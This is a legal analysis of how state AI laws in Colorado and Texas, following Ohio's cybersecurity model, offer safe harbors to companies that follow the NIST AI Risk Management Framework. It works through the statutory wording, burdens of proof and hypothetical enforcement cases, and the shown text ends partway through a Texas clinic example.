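# Safe harbors for following the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in state AI laws

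## The frameworks and the cybersecurity laws that came first

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a person from some or all liability if that person meets stated conditions. In state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the person is usually a company, and the condition is that it follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks. If the state sues, the company can deny the claims and also show the court how it manages its AI systems. If that showing succeeds, the state loses or has a harder case to prove. Colorado enacted the first safe harbor of this kind in 2024 and replaced that law in May 2026 with one that has no such defense. Texas enacted a different version in 2025, in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

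Both legislatures relied on documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards but cannot punish companies that ignore them. Ohio has used this kind of safe harbor for data breaches since 2018, before either AI law was passed.

### Who must prove what

Suppose an attorney general sues a lender under a state AI law, alleging that the lender's credit-scoring model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. The lender's position depends a good deal on the kind of protection the statute offers.

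An affirmative defense lets a defendant escape liability even if the other side proves the violation. The attorney general has to prove the case first. The lender then has to raise the defense and prove each of its conditions. In a civil case, this normally means showing that it is more likely than not that each condition was met. If the court cannot tell whether the lender followed the framework, the defense fails.

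A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court takes as true until the other side produces enough evidence against it. The lender must still prove whatever triggers the presumption, such as that it had a risk-management program. The court then presumes, for example, that the lender took reasonable care, and the attorney general must produce evidence that it did not. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which many states follow in substance, the opponent must produce evidence, but the burden of persuading the court stays where it was. For some presumptions, some states also require the opponent to persuade the court that the presumed fact is false. An attorney general who already had to prove a lack of reasonable care gives up little under the federal rule.

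A right to cure applies earlier, before anyone files suit. It gives a company a period after official notice to fix a violation and avoid a lawsuit or penalty. The lender does not need to have followed any framework before then. It must fix the violation in time and, under many statutes, tell the attorney general in writing what it did. The case reaches court only if the attorney general considers the fix inadequate and sues.

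### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, as Congress had directed in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organizations of any size in any sector. Its main part is a list of outcomes, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups under four functions. The functions are divided into 19 categories, which are broad outcomes, and the categories into 72 subcategories, which are narrower ones.

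| Function | What an organization does under it | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff, keeps an inventory of AI systems | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system for reliability, safety, security, privacy and bias, and tracks it in use | 4 | 22 |
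| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, treats risks in order of priority, responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

The lender in the example would look to Measure 2.11, a subcategory under which an organization evaluates the fairness and bias concerns it identified under Map and documents the results. The subcategory gives no further detail, but NIST suggests ways to reach each outcome in an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook. For Measure 2.11, the suggestions include identifying the groups that a system might harm, measuring the harm with a fairness metric, checking false positive and false negative rates, and looking for inputs, such as ZIP codes, that may stand in for group membership. NIST also suggests that the organization define how large a difference between groups it will accept and what it will do if the difference exceeds that.

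A lender that did all this might keep a table of approval and error rates by group, a note on why it kept ZIP code in the model or removed it, a memo stating the acceptable gap between groups and who approved it, and a log of what the team did when a later check exceeded that gap. The lender chooses the acceptable gap itself. NIST advises setting it in light of the organization's policies, business requirements, the law and ethical standards, but gives no figure. One lender could settle on two percentage points and another on ten, and both could follow Measure 2.11 and document their work equally well, even though the second might still be violating discrimination law.

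Other subcategories go beyond record-keeping. Manage 2.4 covers mechanisms for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Under Measure 2.6, the organization demonstrates that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organizations should follow existing legal and professional rules, or define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. Under Manage 1.3, an organization can respond to a high-priority risk by accepting it, as well as by mitigating, transferring or avoiding it.

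Organizations also do not have to use the whole framework, and may choose among its categories and subcategories. NIST says the actions in it "do not constitute a checklist", and the framework has no score or pass mark. Because NIST does not certify compliance, a company that says it complies with the AI RMF is making an argument about its own practices.

This flexibility makes sense in voluntary guidance, since a hospital's diagnostic system and a music app's recommender need very different amounts of care. NIST also cautions that organizations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and that a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. But when a legislature makes following the framework a condition of legal protection, a court has to decide how much of it an organization must follow to qualify, which NIST did not need to specify for voluntary use.

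### The Generative AI Profile and ISO/IEC 42001

In July 2024 NIST published a companion for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio and other content. This is the document that the Texas law names. NIST uses the word "profile" for an application of the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile, or in full NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) with the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

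- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or false output that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias and uniformity of output
- over-reliance and other problems in how people relate to AI systems
- damage to the integrity of information, including disinformation campaigns
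- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- third-party components that nobody can properly trace

The Profile pairs these risks with just over 200 suggested actions, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. Each action has a number that links it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. Action GV-1.3-007, for example, falls under Govern 1.3 and is to devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk. Action GV-4.3-002 is to set the minimum contents of an incident report, such as the date, a description and who was affected.

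The Profile's coverage is uneven. NIST explains that the suggested actions mainly reflect the four subjects of a public working group (governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure), so many subcategories have no actions. NIST also limited the Profile to risks that had empirical evidence when it was written, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Some actions suit only the developer, who builds or supplies an AI system, and others only the deployer, who uses it. Each organization decides which apply to it. The most natural way for a company to show compliance would be to record whether it took each action in the tables and, if not, why. This record would be longer and more specific than the AI RMF alone calls for, but there would still be no external standard for what counts as passing. The record would also be of little use to the lender,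 whose scoring model generates no content.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it runs its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Any organization that wants certification must follow the clauses, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an explainer from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The early clauses cover the organization's understanding of its own role (for instance, provider, producer, user or partner) and its leadership's commitment.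 An organization may exclude controls it does not need if it justifies the exclusion in writing.

Independent accredited bodies can certify that an organization complies with the standard, typically for three years with annual audits, as Dhiman explains. A certificate is much easier to present to a court than a self-assessment. But the auditor examines the organization's processes. Our lender could hold a valid certificate, have a sound procedure for bias testing, and still operate a model with a large gap between groups, because the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

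### Ohio's Data Protection Act and its successors

In 2018, Ohio's legislature was dealing with a narrower problem, the uncertainty companies faced when customers sued over a data breach. The customers' lawyers would argue that the company should have had better security, and a jury would decide after the fact what security would have been reasonable. The Ohio Data Protection Act offered companies a way to avoid that uncertainty. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a client alert from the law firm Vorys, described it as the first law in the nation to encourage cybersecurity controls by offering an affirmative defense.

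The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* sets out the conditions. A business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. It must design the program to keep the information secure and confidential, protect it against anticipated threats, and prevent unauthorized access likely to result in a material risk of identity theft or fraud. How large the program must be depends on the business's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of security tools.

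The program must also "reasonably conform" to a framework on the statute's list. A business can choose NIST's cybersecurity framework, NIST's more detailed catalogs of security controls, the federal FedRAMP program for cloud services, the controls of the Center for Internet Security, or the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. A business subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health data, can conform to those rules instead. A business that follows the payment card industry's standard must also conform to a framework from the general list.

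Under Ohio's law, a business that relies on a framework has one year to conform after the publisher issues a final revision. NIST issued version 2.0 of its cybersecurity framework in February 2024, for example, so Ohio businesses that relied on it had until February 2025.

A business that meets the conditions has an affirmative defense to tort claims, chiefly negligence, alleging that a failure to implement reasonable security controls led to a data breach. If the defense succeeds, the plaintiff recovers nothing on the claim. The defense covers only torts, so it does not apply when a customer sues over a broken contractual promise to protect data. Because it is an affirmative defense, the business has to prove that it conformed to the framework. Vorys expected this to be difficult for frameworks such as NIST's that have no standard certification process, and the AI RMF presents the same difficulty.

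Utah and Connecticut both enacted variants in 2021. Utah's Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act extends the defense to claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people properly. However good its written program, a company loses the defense if it actually knew of a threat to the data, did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered the breach as a result. Connecticut's law offers less protection. It bars courts from imposing punitive damages on a company with a conforming program, but the company still has to compensate the people it harmed. The bar does not apply if the company's failure to implement reasonable controls resulted from gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct.

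It is hard to tell whether these laws made companies more secure. Their enactment in several states shows only that legislators find safe harbors attractive. Ohio's law creates no register of participating companies and requires no filing, so the defense becomes visible only when a company is sued in tort after a breach and pleads it. If the parties settle first, no judge decides whether the company's security program conformed to a framework. If the defense discourages people from suing, there is no court record of that effect. Comparing breach rates would not easily answer the question either, because the companies most willing to adopt a framework may already have taken security seriously, and businesses whose systems are in other states can also use Ohio's defense.

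States that extended the safe harbor to AI also had to tie it to less settled guidance. One of the NIST catalogs on Ohio's list, Special Publication 800-53, contains about 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that AI had no equivalent at the time, and they recommended that NIST or an industry body write one for the most advanced systems. Colorado passed its AI law the following year. A judge in an Ohio breach case can compare a company's program with 800-53 control by control, but under the AI RMF the judge would have 72 outcomes to work with, and the company could choose which of them to pursue.

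## Colorado's presumption and defense, from enactment in 2024 to repeal in 2026

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, gave the AI RMF legal weight in two places. The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

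### The presumption of reasonable care

Under section 6-1-1703, a court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if the deployer had complied with that section and with any rules the attorney general added. The section required a deployer to run a risk-management program, complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and check each system annually for discrimination. The deployer also had to notify people that a system would help decide their case, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. It had to describe its systems on its website and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general.

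For the presumption, frameworks mattered only to the deployer's risk-management program, which had to be "reasonable considering" four factors. The first was the guidance in the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or a framework designated by the attorney general. The others were the deployer's size and complexity, the nature and scope of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. A small deployer with a simple system could therefore skip parts of the AI RMF and still have a reasonable program. Because the presumption also required notices to consumers, a large deployer that followed all 72 AI RMF subcategories but forgot the notices would not have qualified.

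The Act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk management program and the impact assessment if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and met a few other conditions. These deployers could therefore qualify for the presumption without following any framework.

The presumption's wording was also circular. A deployer had to comply with a section that included the duty of reasonable care itself, so the law literally required a deployer to have used reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. A court would probably have read the requirement as referring only to the section's specific duties, because otherwise the presumption would have had no effect.

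Section 6-1-1702 gave developers a separate presumption that did not require following the AI RMF or any other framework. To earn it, a developer had to give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data, limitations and testing, publish a summary of how it managed discrimination risks, and report those risks when it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination. Following a framework mattered only if a developer needed the affirmative defense, unless the attorney general added a framework requirement to the rules.

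### The affirmative defense

The defense in section 6-1-1706(3) was available to developers, deployers and anyone else the attorney general sued under the Act. It had two parts, and a defendant had to satisfy both.

The defendant first had to discover and cure the violation as a result of feedback that it encouraged deployers or users to give, adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), or an internal review process. If a newspaper or the attorney general's staff found the problem first, the company had no defense, however quickly it fixed the system. Feedback from a rejected job applicant might not have counted, because the applicant is not a deployer of the hiring tool and arguably not a "user" of it either. An earlier version of the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) paired the defense with a 60-day period to cure violations before any enforcement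 action, but the enacted text omitted that period.

The defendant also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" a framework. For the risk-management program, the legislature listed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" another framework, but for the defense it listed the AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001, followed by two alternatives: another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or one that the attorney general designated. This drafting is puzzling because, read literally, it required a company to comply with both of the best-known frameworks or with only one less familiar equivalent.

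This result may have been a drafting error, since it is hard to see why a legislature would want it. But courts usually assume that legislators who choose different words in one statute mean different things. The legislature could also plausibly have wanted a stricter condition for the defense, because it excused a company that had already broken the law, whereas the program was an ordinary duty. A company that followed only the AI RMF might have argued that the AI RMF was "another" recognized framework, though that word most naturally excludes the two already named. The attorney general could have ended the doubt by designating the AI RMF on its own. Without that designation, a cautious company would have followed both frameworks.

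Colorado's defense also required compliance with the "latest version" of the AI RMF and had no grace period after a revision. Ohio's breach law, by contrast, gives a business a year to conform to a revised framework.

The defendant bore the burden of demonstrating "to the attorney general" that it met the conditions. This wording is odd because a judge or jury decides whether a defense raised in court succeeds. It may have meant only that the company had to prove its case against the attorney general as its opponent. Either way, any doubt about whether the company complied with the AI RMF would have counted against it. The presumption and the defense applied only in the attorney general's actions under the Act, so neither helped an employer when a rejected applicant sued under employment discrimination law.

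### A hiring tool, element by element

Suppose a large employer screens job applicants with an AI tool. An internal review finds that the tool selects 50% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, a ratio of 0.60. The employer traces much of the gap to a penalty for breaks in employment and removes that penalty. The rates become 46% and 40%, a ratio of 0.87. The Act contained no numerical test, so neither ratio would have determined whether the employer had violated it.

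The attorney general would first have had to prove a violation. The gap is evidence of a differential impact, but the Act covered only unlawful impacts, and the employer's duty was to take reasonable care. If the employer had run its program, completed its assessments and sent its notices, the court would have presumed that it took reasonable care. The attorney general would then have needed evidence that it had not, such as an email from months earlier in which the tool's developer warned about the penalty. Without it, the claim would probably have failed, and the employer would not have needed the defense.

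If the email exists and the attorney general proves the violation, the employer can raise the defense. An internal review is one of the listed ways to discover a violation, so the employer can easily prove that part of the defense if dated records show that the review led to the fix.

Cure is harder because the Act did not define it. The employer would say that the remaining six-point gap reflects real differences in qualifications, and the attorney general might answer that the gap is still unlawful. The Act also left open whether the employer had to reconsider people the tool had already rejected or only repair the tool for future applicants. If 1,000 people from the second group applied before the fix, the tool selected 300 of them but would have selected 400 at the new rate.

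The employer would next have to show that it complied with the AI RMF, although the framework sets no threshold for compliance. If "and" is read literally, it would also have to show compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. An employer with thorough AI RMF records but no ISO program would then lose the defense, even though it had found the discrimination and fixed it.

As a deployer that had discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination, the employer also had to report it to the attorney general without unreasonable delay, and no later than 90 days after the discovery. If the review ended on March 1, the deadline was May 30. Reporting was not a condition of the defense, but failing to report was a separate violation, and the employer would also have lost the presumption.

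Because the Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful, an employer that sent the report came close to admitting a violation, but it risked committing another if it did not send one. When the attorney general demanded impact assessments and risk policies, the Act exempted them from Colorado's open-records law, but it did not exempt these reports. A rejected applicant's lawyer might have obtained one and used it in a lawsuit where the employer had neither the presumption nor the defense.

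### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

No employer ever had to work through these steps, because the state never enforced the Act. Officials had doubts about it from the start. Polis signed it with "reservations", as the privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). A year later, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told a Senate committee that a bill to amend the Act did not adequately address its "unintended and problematic consequences". He recommended delaying the Act if legislators could not fix those problems in time. On August 28, 2025, Polis signed amendments that moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*.

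On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the Act. It argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). xAI relied on the First Amendment, the limits on state interference with interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. It alleged that the Act compelled and authorized discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Act allowed companies to use AI to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity or to redress past discrimination. The reported arguments concerned the duty to prevent discrimination rather than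 the safe harbors.

The parties then agreed to wait for the legislature. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including investigations, under the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in that legislative session (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives a deadline of June 11, 2026, counted from the new statute, but under the order the 28 days start when the final rules are adopted.

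Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management program, the impact assessment, the presumption and the defense. It instead requires a deployer to notify people that it uses the technology, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

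| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Mandatory for most deployers | None |
| Frameworks named | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | None |
| Presumption for a company that complied | Reasonable care | None |
| Defense | For a company that found and cured its own violation and followed a framework | None |
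| Period to cure after official notice | None | 60 days, until 2030 |

The new Act names neither NIST nor ISO, but the attorney general could draw on their work when writing rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists compatibility with other state, national and international frameworks among its five principles. That principle is an aim for the rules' drafters and does not protect a company that follows a framework.

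The 60-day cure period is the closest substitute for the old defense. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, he must send a notice of violation before suing, and he may sue only if the company fails to cure the violation within 60 days of receiving the notice. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The company need not have found the problem itself. The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cure periods he offered and how many companies failed to cure in time, so Colorado will have the kind of figures that Ohio's breach law never produced. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

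The 2026 Act also provides, in two places, that complying with it is no defense to violating any other law. Developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes, each in proportion to its share of the fault.

### The 2024 text between June 2026 and January 2027

Section 1 of the 2026 Act repeals and replaces the text of the 2024 Act, but under section 5 the new Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only a few provisions, mainly orders to write rules, took effect on signing, and nothing in the new Act suspends the old duties in the meantime. Lawyers commonly say that the 2024 Act "will not take effect", as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) puts it, which is right in practice but does not match the statute.

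The better reading, then, is that the 2024 text remains law until the end of December 2026 and that its duties formally began on June 30. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, and the court order forbids him from doing so for the whole interval, so no company has had a case in which it could raise the safe harbors. In the joint motion that led to the order, quoted by StateScoop, he told the court that he "does not intend to enforce" the 2024 Act or a replacement until rulemaking ends. He also said he would write no rules until the legislative session was over, so he never clarified the presumption or the "and" in the defense.

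The same order delays enforcement of the new Act. The Colorado Attorney General filed proposed rules on August 11, 2026, and they were still in draft at the public hearing on October 26, according to his *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. If he adopted final rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28, 2027, to file its request, and he could not pursue any violation that occurred before the court's ruling or within two weeks after it.

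### Whether clear duties need a safe harbor

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks companies have lost little. Its *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that the new law has "more clear-cut obligations that lessen the need for affirmative defenses", and that businesses can now follow definite rules instead of "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks".

An employer with a duty of reasonable care finds out whether it met that duty only when a court decides. A safe harbor gives it something to check beforehand, which is more useful the vaguer the duty is. Ohio's legislators faced the same problem with "reasonable" data security. By contrast, an employer that must explain a rejection within 30 days can tell whether it is on time by counting the days. A cure period also suits this kind of duty, since a company can usually send a missing explanation late.

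Some of the new duties are less clear, however. It can be hard to tell whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, explains that the attorney general's draft rules presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". A company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. He also wants a grace period or a written enforcement policy, because the attorney general's stated plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would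 not bind the attorney general later. These requests suggest that businesses still want protection where a duty is uncertain.

Only other laws now govern whether a tool discriminates unlawfully, the vaguest of the questions. The employer in the example could face the same lawsuit from rejected applicants as before, and the 2024 safe harbors would not have protected it from that suit. It has lost protection only against a claim by the attorney general that the new Act no longer allows, so Shook, Hardy & Bacon's argument mostly holds on liability. But the 2024 Act also required deployers to check their systems for discrimination every year, and EPIC criticized the replacement for removing "many important safety and testing requirements". Under the new Act, the employer can meet every duty without calculating the two selection rates.

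## The Texas defense of 2025 and what it protects

Texas legislators started with a bill much like Colorado's law and removed most of it before passage. Governor Greg Abbott signed the resulting *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) on June 22, 2025. Its safe harbor, section 552.105(e), describes two situations in which a defendant "may not be found liable" when the attorney general sues.

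One defense covers misuse by somebody else. If a customer deploys a company's general-purpose chatbot to urge people toward suicide, the company is not liable, even if it followed no framework and did nothing to prevent the misuse. This defense is therefore probably more valuable to the developer of a widely used model than the one for following a framework. Read literally, it would also cover a developer that designed a tenant-screening tool to discriminate and sold it to a landlord who used it that way. A court would probably reject that reading, because the Act separately prohibits developing such a tool.

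The other situation is that the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter" through one of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing and red teaming
- following guidelines set by the applicable state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognized AI risk-management framework

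The statute words the last item in a stranger order. It begins "if the defendant substantially complies with", then names the Profile and its alternatives, and then mentions "an internal review process". Lawyers have interpreted this order in different ways.

### Whether following NIST is a defense by itself

Several commentators treat framework compliance as a complete defense. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) presents it as a separate safe harbor, and its quotation from the statute ends with the words about internal review, unconnected to what precedes them. Ferraro and Saber (2025) write in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that a company can show either that it discovered the violation or that it substantially complied with the Profile or a similar framework. The Texas Civil Justice League's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House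 Committee* lists compliance as a separate defense and omits internal review. *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1* (2026), a post by the technology vendor Infonaligy, promotes a "NIST AI RMF safe harbor" to businesses.

The *Bill Analysis* from the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency supports a narrower reading, in which the framework condition applies only to internal review. It places the condition "if the defendant substantially complies" with a framework directly after the internal review process. On this reading, a company that relies on feedback, testing or agency guidelines does not need to comply with a framework.

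Compliance with the framework could also be read as a condition on all four routes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* offers the closest support for this reading. It lists the four routes and ends with "provided that the company" substantially complies. That phrase could apply to the whole list, but it more naturally applies only to the "risk review" just before it.

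The choice of reading decides some cases:

| How the company learned of the violation | Followed a framework? | If compliance is a complete defense | If it is a condition on internal review | If it is a condition on every route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the attorney general's notice | Yes | Protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| From its own red-team test | No | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
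| From an internal review | No | Unclear | Not protected | Not protected |
| From an internal review | Yes | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The grammar supports reading substantial compliance with the Profile as a condition on internal review. Without the "if" clause, the sentence still says that the defendant discovers a violation through an internal review process. If the "if" clause stood alone as a separate defense, it would directly follow "through", which is ungrammatical. Treating compliance as a complete defense also has an unlikely result, because a company could deliberately build a chatbot that encourages self-harm, never look for problems, and escape liability because its paperwork substantially matched the Profile.

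The bill's history gives some support to applying the condition to every route. State Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced House Bill 149 in March 2025, and his text (Capriglione, in *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*) gave an affirmative defense to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. After the words "an internal review process", the text continued "; and is otherwise in compliance with" a framework. Those words seem to describe the defendant, whichever route it used, as they did in Colorado's law. But the House committee rewrote the clause and put the condition inside the item on internal review. In April the committee adopted the rewritten bill without objection and approved it 13 to 0, according to the minutes of the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency (2025).

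Both chambers then left the clause unchanged. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) refers only to discovering a violation "in certain manners", which does not clarify the clause. A court will probably have to settle the question, because the Act gives the attorney general no express power to write rules and bars the new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council from issuing binding guidance.

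If the narrower reading is right, following NIST will seldom decide a case. A company that finds a problem by running its model on sample data can say it found the problem through testing, and then it doesn't need to have followed a framework. Following NIST matters mainly when a review of records or procedures reveals a problem that testing the model would not have.

### What the clause leaves out

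The clause does not name ISO/IEC 42001, although Capriglione's introduced text did. The standard very likely still qualifies as "another" internationally recognized framework, as does the AI RMF. An opponent could object that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, not a risk-management framework, but much of it concerns AI risk. The general wording is useful because the Act covers any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs. The Profile hardly fits a scoring model, but a company with one can rely on the AI RMF or the ISO standard instead.

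More importantly, the enacted clause requires a company only to discover the violation, while the introduced bill required it to discover and cure the violation, as Colorado's law did. Under a separate section, the attorney general cannot sue a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of notice and documents the fix. So the companies that need the defense are mostly those that did not or could not fix the violation, or that disagree with the attorney general about whether they fixed it.

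The text protects a company that found a violation, stopped it and could not undo the harm, which makes sense. But it also protects a company that found a violation and let it continue. The attorney general could argue that a cure is still required, because the committee's analysis called the new scenarios "substantially similar" to the old affirmative defense, which required one. That argument is weak, since the committee deleted the requirement, presumably on purpose.

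The clause also sets no deadline for discovery. If an investigative demand arrives in May and the company tests its system in June and finds a violation, nothing in the text disqualifies that discovery, even though the investigation prompted it. If a formal notice had already identified the violation, the company would find it harder to argue that it discovered anything.

The wording on feedback raises a similar problem, because it could cover the attorney general's own notice. The introduced bill counted only feedback that a company encouraged deployers or users to give. The enacted text counts feedback from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred". The attorney general fits that description and must send a notice before suing. If the notice counted as feedback, every defendant would have a defense, so a court would almost certainly look for a way to exclude it.

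The committee also removed the label "affirmative defense". The Act does not specify who must prove the discovery took place, but the burden would probably fall on the company, because it is relying on an exception and has the records.

### How little there is to defend

The employer in the Colorado example, whose hiring tool selected 50% of one group and 30% of another, would hardly need a safe harbor in Texas. The Texas Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. The attorney general would need other evidence, such as a manager's message asking for a tool that would screen out the second group.

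The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads the Act as not covering job applicants, because the Act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. However, the ban on discrimination protects any "protected class" and does not use the word "consumer", so the exclusion may affect only who can file a complaint.

The other main prohibitions on private companies also depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. It may not develop or deploy AI with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights, or develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also may not intentionally develop or distribute a system that conducts sexual text conversations while imitating a child. "Sole intent" is a very demanding standard, because a company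 can point to any other purpose it had for the system.

The discrimination ban does not apply to insurers' insurance services if other laws on unfair practices cover them, and a federally insured bank that complies with all banking laws counts as complying with the ban. The Act also creates a sandbox program that lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the state licenses it would otherwise need, but the state cannot waive the Act's prohibitions for participants.

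A defense based on discovering a violation fits awkwardly with these rules, since people do not usually discover what they intend. It could help a large company if an engineer or local manager acted with an unlawful purpose, the law attributed that purpose to the company, and someone else in the company discovered the violation.

The defense fits better where the Act requires no intent, because a company can break such a rule by accident and find out later. For example, health care providers must tell patients when their care involves AI, and Ferraro and Saber read this duty as covering private providers. A company that violates Texas's older law on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face geometry, also violates the new Act.

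The Act also contains a presumption that appears to be left over from an earlier bill. Under section 552.105(c), the court presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but no provision in the chapter requires reasonable care. The duty comes from House Bill 1709 of December 2024, the first version of the Act (Capriglione, in *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). That bill required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and created a presumption that they had done so if they met its other duties. For developers and deployers, those duties included having a risk-management policy that took account of the Generative AI Profile.

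House Bill 149 dropped the duty of care but kept the presumption of reasonable care for companies that met their duties to prevent prohibited uses. The House committee then removed that condition, so the presumption now covers everyone, even though the chapter imposes no duty of care. The presumption might matter in a biometric case, because the older biometric law requires companies to protect biometric identifiers with reasonable care. In other cases, a defendant could at most argue that a careful company is less likely to have intended harm.

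### A case from complaint to defense

Suppose a chain of private clinics uses AI to help diagnose patients, and one clinic fails to tell 40 of its patients about the AI. The Act requires this disclosure by the date treatment begins, except in an emergency. One patient finds out and complains through the attorney general's website. Ferraro and Saber point out that the complaint need not be sworn or verified, and that one complaint is enough to start an investigation.

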